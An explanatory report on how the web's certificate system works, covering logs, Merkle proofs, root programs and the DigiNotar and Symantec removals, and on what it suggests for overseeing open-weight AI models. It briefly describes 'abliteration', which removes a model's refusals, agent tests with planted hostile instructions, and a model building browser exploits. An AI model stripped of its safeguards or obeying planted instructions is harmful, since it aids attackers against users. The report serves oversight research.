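# Overseeing millions of deployed AI models with tools borrowed from web security: public logs, gatekeepers and revocation

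## How websites come to be trusted, and what oversight of AI models would require

The web public key infrastructure, or web PKI, lets a browser check that it has reached the site whose address the user typed. It dates from the mid-1990s, and private companies run nearly all of it. A handful make browsers and operating systems, and several dozen issue the certificates that vouch for websites. Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller, in *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet*, study it as a case of private firms supplying a worldwide collective good, since it protects billions of users who pay nothing for it directly. Its operators have since added public records of who issued each certificate, procedures for expelling careless issuers, and ways to revoke a certificate before it expires.

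Highly capable AI models pose a roughly similar problem. Many now circulate as files that anyone can copy, and a person who finds a copy may not know where it came from, who is responsible for it or how anyone could withdraw it. Whether the web's tools, or similar ones, would help depends on details of both systems, and explaining those details requires some technical terms.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

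A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same file by comparing hashes.

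A digital signature ties a document to a key. The signer's software generates two large, mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. To sign a document, the software hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document, and the check fails if somebody has altered the document. Working out the private key from the public one would take more computation than anyone has.

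None of this establishes whose key it is. An impostor can generate a key pair and put a bank's name on it. Srivastava and colleagues regard establishing who holds a key as the hard part of web security. Two parties can encrypt a conversation without help, but tying a key to its rightful holder takes a third party whom both accept. On the web, that third party is a certificate authority. It checks that an applicant controls a website name, then signs a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to that name.

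### One visit to a bank

Stark (2023), in *The Dirty Laundry of the Web PKI*, starts from the question of how someone who types an address can know that the connection leads to the real site. Without a reliable answer, a capable attacker can pose as the site and read or change what passes over the connection, as Ma (2021) points out in *Understanding the Trust Relationships of the Web PKI*. The customers of a bank, here an imaginary one at bank.example, have an obvious stake in preventing this.

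Before any customer visits the site, the bank generates a key pair, keeps the private key on its server and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The authority tests whether the applicant controls bank.example, typically by asking it to publish a random value there, and then signs a certificate containing the name, the public key and an expiry date. The authority checks only control of the name for the basic kind of certificate, but for some other kinds it also looks into the company behind the site.

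When a customer opens the page, the server sends this certificate to the browser. The browser checks that the name matches the address, that the certificate has not expired and that the signature comes from an authority it accepts. The server must also sign some fresh data with its private key, which an impostor with only a copy of the certificate could not do. The browser sends confidential data only after these checks succeed.

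The fourth party, which most users never hear of, is the root program, the team that keeps the list a browser uses to decide which authorities to accept. The list comes with the browser or the operating system. An authority on the list usually signs for a subordinate authority, which signs the bank's certificate, so the browser follows a short chain of signatures until it reaches a key on the list. Srivastava and colleagues count six lists, two of them minor; Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google each keep one. An authority can lose its place on a list. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion*, Google's policy sets minimum requirements for staying on its list as well as for joining it.

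A browser maker has examined the authorities on the list and decided to accept them. They are at the top of the chain, so no further signature vouches for them. In *From Chains to Trees*, Hurst distinguishes the graph of signatures from the hierarchy of accountability, and locates nearly every interesting failure of the system in the gap between them. The signatures show which authority vouched for the bank, but why anyone should accept that authority's word, and when they should stop, is a matter of governance.

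If a check fails, the browser shows a warning page. The site still works, and users can often click through, but most turn back. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as the only real penalty the system has. It works because nearly everyone who visits a website uses a browser, and the browser is an enforcement point, a place where software can refuse whatever fails a check.

A valid certificate establishes little. In Hurst's example, a certificate for a payments address shows that whoever controls that name is at the other end of the connection, but not whether they are an approved vendor or a trusted partner. A swindler who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it.

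The original design also relied on optimistic assumptions. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* lists three, which are that authorities would not issue certificates fraudulently, that browsers would honour cancellations, and that the list of accepted authorities would stay stable. All three proved false, and the tools discussed here were either created or strengthened in response. A public log lets anyone read the certificates recorded in it, so the bank can discover one that somebody else obtained in its name. A root program can stop accepting an authority that issues such certificates, which makes that authority's certificates useless to any site that wants to reach the browser's users. Revocation cancels a single certificate before it expires, for instance because a thief has copied the bank's private key. Expiry also limits how long a compromised certificate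 can be misused, without anyone having to act, and Zeltser reports that the industry cut the maximum life of a certificate from 60 months in 2012 to 200 days in 2026.

### Models, copies and agents

A trained AI model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough hardware can run the model. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a leading Chinese model, lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a large external drive, but running the model takes many data-centre chips.

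Developers offer models in two main ways. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, copy and alter. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares how much control each gives the developer in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The provider of a hosted model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, and withdraw the model altogether. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up these options, because users can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. AISI also sees benefits in open weights. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own tasks, and because nobody can take the model back, they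 can rely on it staying available and unchanged.

People make derivative models by training an existing model further on their own data, merging several models into one, or compressing the weights to save memory. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, describes an everyday case. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, using a compressed version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16. The testers reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, partly to check that compression had not done much harm. The two versions therefore perform almost alike, but every file of compressed weights has a different hash from its original. A more serious alteration is "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse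 harmful requests. CAISI warns that open-weight models are vulnerable to it, and that its own results, which came from prompting alone, therefore give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

CAISI got the weights from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website that stores and distributes models). It then ran them on its own cloud servers and sent no queries to Z.ai. A criminal could do the same, leaving Z.ai with no queries to monitor.

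An agent is a model that takes actions through software, such as reading files, sending messages, running programs or buying things. A person sets the goal but may check little of what the agent does along the way. In one test, CAISI gives agents work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and plants hostile instructions in that material to see whether they carry them out. Oversight of agents has to cover more than the model's weights, because an agent's instructions, tools and accounts also affect what it does, and one set of weights can run any number of agents at once for unconnected owners.

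### The three jobs of oversight

An October 2026 experiment by the research group Epoch AI illustrates the need. According to the summary in its *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a successor to the model that CAISI tested, used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Suppose a criminal did this with an altered copy of such a model, and investigators later found the weights on a rented server.

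The investigators would first want to identify the model they had found and establish its provenance, the record of who made it, from what and how. A matching hash would identify the model if the criminal had used the published files unchanged. If the copy had been altered, the investigators would need either a trustworthy record of the alterations or some way to infer the model's ancestry from its weights.

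Accountability is about who answers for the model. The candidates here include Z.ai, whoever removed the safeguards, the hub that distributed the result, the company that rented out the server, and the criminal. Good provenance narrows down who did what, but who owes what to whom depends on law and contract. Even a complete record may not identify a person, because it might lead to a pseudonymous account that its owner abandoned months ago.

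Incident response means finding the other copies of a harmful model, warning the people who run them and stopping the harm. Some will be innocent, such as a small firm that built a product on the altered copy without knowing what was in it. The provider of a hosted model can do most of this on its own servers. For an open-weight model, the work falls to hubs, cloud companies and anyone known to hold a copy.

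Succeeding at one of these jobs does not ensure success at the others. A hub can delete a dangerous file within an hour without knowing who made it, and a developer can sign a model that nobody can later withdraw.

### How far high capability has spread

How much all this matters depends on what the models in circulation can do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. A model's lag is the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a composite index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 points, against 368 for the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi's lag was 93 days, and that of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days. These figures grow by a day every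 day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

Three months is probably a low estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles Raschka's index, also publishes a broader one. In October it rebuilt the broader index so that 60% of it rests on tests with private questions or held-out answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. The firm swapped several tests at the same time, so secrecy may not explain the whole jump, and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model on one of the coding tests. But *How far behind are open models?*, which compared 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models trailing by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 on private ones. A plausible reason, which Epoch AI also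 offers, is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests.

Most other estimates for 2026 lie between these extremes. Epoch AI put the average lag from January to May at four months, or six under a stricter rule for what counts as catching up. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to a closed OpenAI model from six months earlier. For cyberattack skills, AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3. All of these comparisons use closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka and Epoch AI both caution that companies may have had stronger models in private, which would make the true lag longer.

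Downloadable models lag hosted ones by three to ten months, depending on the test. For oversight, it may matter more that they do catch up. Models whose files nobody can recall can now do much of what only hosted models could do in early 2026, and if the pattern holds, they will match today's best hosted models some time in 2027.

The pattern might not hold. Companies decide whether to publish the weights of each new model, and governments can intervene. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records that within six weeks that summer, a major American laboratory returned to publishing weights and Washington debated banning them, then decided against it. Hardware also limits the spread, since far more people can download a model of Kimi's size than can run it. The web's tools become interesting for AI if models spread widely, but this report does not forecast that they will. If the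 most capable models stayed on the servers of a few providers, a regulator could go to those providers directly and would have much less use for public logs, gatekeepers and revocation.

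## What a public append-only log can prove

The transparency log relies more on mathematics than the web's other two tools do. If certificates were simply listed on a website, its operator could later delete an embarrassing entry, insert a backdated one or show different lists to different visitors. Readers could detect the first two by keeping a full copy and comparing it every day, but few would bother. A Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes, lets them make those checks with little data and computation. It helps much less with the third problem, which the web has only partly solved.

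### A tree of eight entries

For example, suppose a log has eight entries, numbered 1 to 8. The log's software hashes each entry to produce eight hashes, *a* to *h*. It then pairs neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, so that *ab* = H(*a*, *b*), where H is the hash function. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left.

```
                 root
            /            \
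        abcd              efgh
       /    \            /    \
     ab      cd        ef      gh
    /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
   a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
```

Written out in full:

root = H( H( H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*) ), H( H(*e*, *f*), H(*g*, *h*) ) )

The root is 32 bytes long, but it fixes all eight entries and their order. Altering entry 2 changes *b*, and therefore *ab*, *abcd* and the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries, and publishes the result, called a signed tree head.

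Suppose a bank wants to confirm that entry 6 is its own certificate. It already has the certificate and the signed root. The operator sends it an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes, *e*, *gh* and *abcd*, and the bank's software does the rest:

1. It hashes the certificate, which gives *f*.
2. It hashes *e* and *f* together, which gives *ef*.
3. It hashes *ef* and *gh* together, which gives *efgh*.
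4. It hashes *abcd* and *efgh* together and compares the result with the signed root.

If the two hashes match, the certificate is in the tree. An operator who had left it out could produce a match only by finding two different inputs with the same hash. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the specification that web logs were built on, puts a 0 byte in front of every entry and a 1 byte in front of every pair before hashing, so that an operator can't present the pair *a*, *b* as if it were an entry.

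A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the bank saved the root when the log had six entries. The tree then had four entries on the left and two on the right, so the old root was H(*abcd*, *ef*). To link it to the new root, the operator sends *abcd*, *ef* and *gh*. The bank first checks that H(*abcd*, *ef*) equals the root it saved, then that H(*abcd*, H(*ef*, *gh*)) equals the new one. Both calculations use the same *abcd* and *ef*, so if the operator had altered, removed or reordered any of the first six entries, one of the checks would fail.

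Both proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log2(*n*) hashes, rounded up. For three million entries that is 22 hashes, or 704 bytes, and for a billion it is 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

The tree has no such shortcut for proving that an entry is absent. Entries are stored in order of arrival, so a bank that wants to know whether the log contains any other certificate in its name has to read every entry or pay someone to do so.

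### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, the web's system of certificate logs, in response to a break-in at the certificate authority DigiNotar. Before issuing a certificate, an authority prepares a "pre-certificate", which has the same contents plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority signs the pre-certificate and submits it to several logs. Each log checks that the signatures lead back to an authority it recognises, which keeps out spam and ensures that every entry has an identifiable issuer. The log then returns a signed timestamp, and the authority embeds the timestamps in the final certificate. Laurie and colleagues' rules treat a wrongly issued pre-certificate as a wrongly issued certificate, so an authority cannot escape blame by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

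The timestamp is the operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree, not proof that the operator has done so. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, a 2023 critique on the security blog Educated Guesswork, explains why. If logs produced a new tree once a day and authorities waited for an inclusion proof, a new website would wait twelve hours on average for its certificate. Authorities were used to issuing certificates in seconds and had little to gain from the scheme, so Google accepted a promise instead.

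The promise has a deadline, the maximum merge delay, which has usually been 24 hours. If the tree still lacks the certificate after that deadline, the tree and the valid timestamp together are evidence that the operator broke the promise. Without a deadline, the operator could always claim that it would add a missing certificate later.

Newer logs have almost closed this gap. *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* describes software that collects submissions for up to a second and adds them to the tree before returning the timestamps, which takes about 0.7 seconds on average. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* limits the merge delay of such logs to one minute. The limit is not zero because an entry can be in the tree slightly before outsiders can see it there (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). The certificate authority Let's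 Encrypt decided to run only the newer type of log and scheduled the shutdown of its older ones for February 2026 (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*).

Browsers make the system compulsory. Chrome rejects a certificate valid for up to 180 days unless it carries timestamps from two logs, and requires three if the certificate lasts longer. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Until 2022, one of the logs also had to be run by Google, but *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) announced the end of that requirement. Other major browsers have similar rules.

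Running and checking the logs involves three separate jobs. The log operator accepts submissions, signs timestamps and maintains the tree. A monitor downloads every new entry, recalculates the root to check that it matches the signed one, and looks for certificates that should not exist. The bank can run its own monitor or hire a service that alerts it whenever a certificate for bank.example appears. An auditor checks the log using only part of its data. It might request a consistency proof between two tree heads it holds, or an inclusion proof for a certificate whose merge delay has passed.

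No major browser acts as an auditor, although browsers are well placed to do so because they see the certificates that attackers use. Asking a log about a certificate would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. It also would not stop an attack in progress, because a dishonest authority working with dishonest logs could always date its timestamps so that the certificate looked too new to check.

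Chrome instead spot-checks a small share of connections, according to Educated Guesswork. It checks whether Google already knows of their timestamps, using a query that does not identify the exact certificate. If Google should know of a timestamp but does not, Chrome uploads the certificate. Users who choose a higher level of protection send in a sample of certificates directly. This practice, called timestamp auditing, can reveal a broken promise only after the browser has accepted the certificate, and everyone has to rely on Google to do the checking.

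Browsers check the log operators' signatures but not the Merkle trees. Educated Guesswork therefore concludes that the trees are mostly unnecessary overhead, and that a log that simply signed certificates and published them on a website would protect users about as well and be far easier to run. But others do use the trees. Google's engineers run a monitor that checks every log Chrome accepts for missing certificates and inconsistent trees, according to slides on transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs. Without signed roots, an operator could rewrite last month's entries and deny it, and an outsider with an old copy couldn't prove the change.

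### Split views

Consistency proofs stop an operator from rewriting the history it has shown to one reader, but not from showing a different history to another, which is called a split view. For example, a dishonest operator could build two trees of eight entries that differ only in entry 6, which is a forged certificate for bank.example in the first tree and a harmless certificate for a bakery in the second. The operator would show the first tree to anyone checking on behalf of the victim, and the second to the bank's monitor. The inclusion proofs would work for both trees. If the operator added each new certificate to both trees, the consistency proofs would work too, and neither reader would notice anything wrong.

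If an operator shows conflicting logs to different readers, they can expose this by comparing the signed tree heads they received. Two tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots are conclusive evidence, because the operator signed both. If the sizes differ, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce.

Laurie and colleagues therefore wanted everyone who uses a log to "gossip", meaning exchange tree heads, but left the method to a later document. Browsers never adopted gossip. According to Educated Guesswork, one browser has no easy way to find and contact another, and the internet's standards body eventually abandoned a complicated draft on the subject. Gossip suits some other systems better. Apple's iMessage uses it to protect a log of users' keys, since the phones already exchange messages. Monitors can also compare tree heads among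 themselves, and Google tests whether the logs that Chrome accepts look the same from every vantage point.

Independent witnesses offer a more organised defence. A witness is a server that stores the last tree head it received from each log. When a log's operator publishes a new tree head, it must send the witness a consistency proof, and the witness signs the tree head only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any tree head with too few witness signatures. They can check the signatures without contacting anyone, which protects their privacy.

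How much protection this gives depends on how many signatures readers require. If readers share a list of five witnesses and require three signatures, any two groups of three have at least one witness in common. That witness would have to sign two conflicting histories, which an honest witness would refuse to do. Requiring four signatures raises the overlap to at least three witnesses. Requiring only two would let the operator get each history signed by a different pair, even if every witness behaved correctly. The operator could also show the browser and the monitor different histories if they relied on entirely different witnesses.

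Witnesses for general use are still scarce. Google's log team runs several for development and testing, but the production version is still in preparation, according to the team's page on transparency.dev. The same team is behind ArmoredWitness, which is described in another transparency.dev post as the first sustainable network able to serve many kinds of log. A network with one organisation behind it protects poorly against that organisation, and the post includes a call for more independent operators.

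The web may get something like witnesses as a by-product of preparing for quantum computers. Signatures that can withstand such computers are large, and a certificate with several of them would slow down every connection. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a programme to address this with a new type of certificate. In the draft standard, the IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2025), each authority keeps a log of everything it issues, and outside "cosigners" check the log and sign its tree heads. The certificate then carries a proof of inclusion in the log, instead of the promise of inclusion that today's certificates carry. The design is still being tested, and Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, invited organisations to apply from July 2026 to run trial cosigners.

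### Who can be blamed, and on whose word

So many parties check one another that it is hard to tell by inspection whom a user still has to trust. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) works this out using Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. Researchers describe each party's permitted steps as formal rules, and Tamarin either proves that a property holds in every possible run, with any number of participants, or produces a run in which it fails. Tamarin assumes an attacker who can read, block, alter and replay any network message but cannot break the cryptography. In the paper's model, the attacker can also take over authorities, logs and monitors.

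Treitz and Künnemann started from authenticity, which means that every certificate a browser accepts has correct contents. Logs cannot guarantee this, because a dishonest certificate authority can always sign something false. They therefore asked for accountability, which requires that when authenticity fails, the evidence is enough to identify everyone whose misconduct caused the failure and nobody else. If the evidence implicates no one, authenticity must have held. An earlier hand proof had found Certificate Transparency accountable. Treitz and Künnemann object that the proof's definition of accountability guaranteed at most that someone responsible could be identified, and that it allowed only authorities to be blamed.

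They also defined transparency as a separate property. If a browser has accepted a certificate, anyone who later checks either of the logs that timestamped it must find it there. The results for five designs follow.

| Design | Who must be honest for the right authority to get the blame | Can an honest monitor expose a log that hides entries? |
|---|---|---|
| No logs | An outsider who verifies certificates with site owners | Does not apply |
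| Certificate Transparency | The monitor and the logs | No |
| With gossip about tree heads | The monitor and the logs | Yes |
| With timestamp auditing | The monitor | Yes |
| With auditing and signed receipts | None of the authorities, logs or monitors | Yes |

Ordinary Certificate Transparency can fail to assign blame when logs are corrupt. A corrupt authority issues a false certificate, corrupt logs supply the timestamps, and the browser accepts it. When an honest monitor reads one of those logs, the operator shows it a tree without the entry, so the monitor has nothing to report and neither the authority nor the log is blamed. If the logs are honest, the monitor finds the certificate and the proof of accountability holds. The proof also covers cases where one authority has signed for another. The blame then falls on the subordinate that issued the certificate, unless the authority above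 it had failed to declare that subordinate in the industry's public database.

With gossip, a monitor that receives a tree head from a browser can show that the log gave the two of them conflicting histories, and can rightly blame the log. But the monitor has never seen the certificate that the browser accepted, so it cannot tell whether any authority issued a false one. A dishonest operator could even raise a false alarm by hiding a legitimate certificate. Timestamp auditing does better because the browser hands over the certificate itself, which bears the authority's signature. Treitz and Künnemann conclude more generally that what is made public determines who can be held responsible.

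Auditing still depends on the monitor acting on what it receives, and a corrupt monitor could ignore a false certificate. With the receipts in the last row, the monitor signs for each certificate it has seen, so a site owner who later discovers a false one can show that the monitor had seen it and did nothing. Treitz and Künnemann added receipts to find out whether such a design was possible. Browsers would have to require a receipt before accepting a certificate, and nobody has proposed deploying that.

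Even with honest logs, the proofs guarantee transparency only after the merge delay has passed, because until then a certificate can be in use but absent from the tree without anyone having broken a rule. The test for blame must also wait until then, or honest operators could be blamed. With a 24-hour delay, an attacker has up to a day during which monitors may be unable to see the false certificate, which is long enough to intercept someone's banking session. The one-minute limit on newer logs removes most of that window.

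These guarantees cover only the certificates that somebody audits. If Chrome checks each certificate with probability *p*, and an attacker uses false certificates on *n* participating browsers, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were one in a thousand, for example, an attack on 5,000 browsers would almost certainly be detected, but an attack on ten would have only about a 1% chance of being detected. Auditing can therefore catch mass interception, but it will usually miss surveillance of a few chosen people.

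For every other connection, users still depend on the logs. Browsers accept logs from seven or eight operators and require timestamps from two. Since an attacker can choose which two, Treitz and Künnemann conclude that all but one of the operators must be honest, or at least unwilling to collude. The browsers' lists of accepted logs are also nearly identical. Treitz and Künnemann see little reason for a website to use a log that Chrome does not accept, so in effect Google decides which logs everyone relies on.

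The proofs assume that Merkle trees work perfectly and that the monitor reaches each log over an authenticated connection. Without authentication, somebody on the network could replay an honest log's old answer and make its operator look guilty. Real monitors authenticate logs by connecting over HTTPS and using published lists of the logs' keys. The proofs also make a more demanding assumption, that the monitor knows which certificates are correct. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, but Google, whose monitor receives certificates for the whole web, would have to ask site owners.

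### What no log proves

A log checks that a recognised authority signed a certificate, but hashing cannot show whether the authority should have signed it. If a swindler tricked the authority, the false certificate enters the log as easily as a genuine one. Laurie and colleagues warn that a timestamp does not guarantee correct issuance. A false certificate can also remain valid after it is logged, because the site's owner may not have looked at the log, or may have complained to an authority that refused to cancel the certificate.

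*The Architecture of Accountability*, a set of slides by Blauzvern, an engineer on Google's open-source security team, offers a useful test for any proposed log. The test is to identify who makes the claim, who relies on it, who can check it and who acts if it is false. Bank transactions pass because account holders know what they spent and can complain to the bank or the government. A food diary kept for a nutritionist fails because nobody else knows what the patient ate, so the patient could lie about every meal even if the entries were stored in a flawless Merkle tree.

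A log whose entries are all true can still list unsafe software. Publishers can log the hash of each program they release so that users can confirm they received the same file as everyone else. If a publisher puts malicious code into a program before logging it, every user will get the same malicious file, with a valid inclusion proof. The log does preserve evidence of what the publisher released and when, which helps later investigations.

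A log also cannot show that it is complete. It contains only what people submit, so something else has to make them submit. On the web, browsers do this by rejecting certificates without timestamps from logs. Chrome does not treat issuing an unlogged certificate as a violation, so an authority can still issue one for software that never checks for timestamps, such as a company's internal systems. Even a copy of Chrome stops requiring timestamps after 70 days without an updated list of accepted logs, because it could no longer recognise newer logs and would start rejecting legitimate sites.

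## The web's record of catching bad certificates and removing their issuers

Site owners and outside researchers do much of the reading of the web's logs, and root programs take most of the action on what they find. Both practices took their present form after a break-in at a Dutch certificate authority in 2011, when the logs did not yet exist.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar issued certificates for ordinary websites and for the Dutch government's online services. According to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, an intruder left traces in the company's systems from 17 June 2011 and created 531 false certificates for 344 website names. iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt* reports that the first was created on 10 July and that the intruder had broken into every server DigiNotar used to issue certificates, including one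 for government services.

One false certificate was valid for any domain ending in google.com. Somebody used it to pose as Google to people in Iran, which made it possible to read whatever they sent, including passwords. Investigators could estimate the scale because many browsers checked with DigiNotar's server whether the certificate was still valid. According to a summary of the interim findings by the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news service, these checks came from about 300,000 internet addresses between 4 and 29 August, more than 99% of them in Iran. The final count was 298,140. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of people, since a household may share one address and a phone may use several.

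An Iranian user discovered the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Fraudulent Google Certificate Put Iranian Users At Risk for Two Months* (2011). Google said in *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) that Chrome had detected the false certificate and protected its users. Chrome could do this because Google had built in a list of the keys allowed to certify its own sites. Other browsers had no such list, and Chrome's list would not have helped the owners of most of the other 343 names.

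DigiNotar had found and cancelled some of the false certificates six weeks before the removal, including some for Mozilla's own add-ons site, without telling Mozilla. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives this silence as one reason for removing the company permanently. Another was that nobody knew how many false certificates there were. The break-in had left gaps in the server logs, so DigiNotar could not list everything it had signed, and a browser maker cannot block certificates one by one without a list.

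The removal took several attempts. Mozilla first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued for Dutch public services, because the Dutch government had assured it that they came from a separate, unaffected process. The government withdrew that assurance after auditing the company, and Mozilla ended the exemption. By then Google had put all of DigiNotar's certificates on a permanent block list in Chrome, according to The Register (2011). A few days later Mozilla (2011) issued another update that explicitly blocked DigiNotar. Mozilla had already deleted DigiNotar from its list of accepted authorities, but browsers could still have accepted its certificates if another accepted authority had signed DigiNotar's key. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September.

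### How a root program supervises authorities

Each root program writes its own rules, but those of the main programs are broadly alike. The general test in Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), for example, is whether an authority's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of accepting it. An applicant must have generated its root key within the last five years, and an auditor must attest to how it did so. The applicant must also have passed at least one complete audit and must use the key only for website certificates.

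Once admitted, an authority needs a full audit every year with no gaps in coverage, and Google can order more. Audits alone have been a weak safeguard. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, examined 379 incidents up to February 2019 and found 25 in which an audit report was late, missing, wrong or misleading. In seven incidents, the auditor was the main offender.

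Public incident reports give root programs a second source of evidence. Any breach of the policy counts as an incident, however small its effect, and the authority must report it on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. If the authority then misses a deadline for fixing the problem, it must file another report. Many reports concern trivial breaches. For example, Let's Encrypt, the most widely used authority, forgot to state in its rulebook by the deadline of 15 June 2026 that it followed Google's policy, and aaron (2026) filed a public report on its behalf.

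Reporting was not compulsory when Serrano and colleagues did their study. Certificate authorities had reported only 67 of the 379 incidents themselves, and outsiders revealed the rest. The present rule makes failing to report an incident a separate offence, which addresses DigiNotar's silence in 2011. The rule still depends on the authority noticing the problem or someone else catching the omission.

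Chrome's log policy still allows unlogged certificates, but since 15 June 2026 Google's Chrome root program has required authorities to log every pre-certificate before issuing the certificate itself. An authority that skips this step risks removal from Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

Google can, at its own discretion, remove an authority, limit which of its certificates Chrome accepts, or impose other restrictions. Whoever buys an authority cannot assume they will inherit its place on the list. Mozilla discusses applications in public before deciding, but it also keeps the final say. The one limit on this discretion is that nobody, including Google, can grant exceptions to the Baseline Requirements, the minimum rules that browser makers and authorities agree on in the CA/Browser Forum.

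### Removals since 2017

Root programs have used these powers against authorities of every size. The table compares five removals. Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary share a row because Google removed them together.

| Authority | Cause | Main evidence | Notice | Effect on sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Poor control over issuance, including by outside partners | Log entries, followed by a long public inquiry | About 7 and 13 months before Chrome's two cut-offs | Sites had to replace working certificates early |
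| TrustCor, 2022 | Suspected ties to a surveillance business | Company records and analysis of an email app | None in Firefox for new certificates | Firefox accepted existing certificates until they expired |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking and broken promises to improve | Public incident reports | Over 4 months in Chrome | Existing certificates kept working in Chrome |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Compliance failures and lack of improvement | Public incident reports | 2 months in Chrome | Existing certificates kept working in Chrome |

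Symantec's case shows the logs working as intended. In 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that Symantec's staff had issued without permission as a test. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the logs and found more unauthorised certificates. Google's engineers concluded that the problem covered at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec admitted to 127, called the larger figure exaggerated and said that no consumer had come to harm. The figures differed partly because Google included certificates issued without proper supervision, even if their contents were correct.

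Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert while browsers were still preparing to stop trusting Symantec's certificates. In October 2018, a year after the plan became public, Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates.

The number of incidents does not explain why root programs removed Symantec. Serrano and colleagues attribute 18 incidents to Symantec's roots and 60 to those of DigiCert, the company that took over Symantec's customers. Most of DigiCert's incidents originated with other organisations issuing under its roots, and a large authority has more chances to make mistakes. Root programs also consider how serious an incident was and how the authority dealt with it.

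TrustCor was removed on a different kind of evidence. Researchers and journalists found that it shared officers and owners with a firm that had distributed spyware in phone apps. TrustCor denied wrongdoing, and nobody produced a false certificate it had issued. Mozilla concluded from TrustCor's answers that the risk of keeping it outweighed the benefit. A public log could not have revealed this risk, because every TrustCor certificate in it may have been correct.

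Entrust had one of the best records for candour in the earlier data, having reported six of its eight incidents itself, but Google still decided to remove it in 2024. Google complained that Entrust kept promising to improve and then failed to, and that it was repeatedly slow to cancel faulty certificates. Google (2025) gave much the same reasons for removing Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, citing a pattern of compliance failures and no measurable progress after public incidents. It cited no attack on users in either case.

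Browser makers removed DigiNotar after an attack on hundreds of thousands of people. Since then, the grounds for removal have widened to include suspicious ownership and sloppy administration. This is sensible if sloppiness predicts disasters. It plausibly does, but the removals cannot confirm it, because nobody knows whether Entrust or Netlock would ever have issued a certificate that hurt someone.

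Famous cases are also a poor sample of what goes wrong. Of the incidents Serrano and colleagues collected, 146 involved incorrect fields in certificates, while only 12 involved a certificate that had definitely gone to the wrong party and 11 a break-in. They attributed 91 incidents to software bugs and another 52 to authorities that knew the rules but put their business or testing first. The collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

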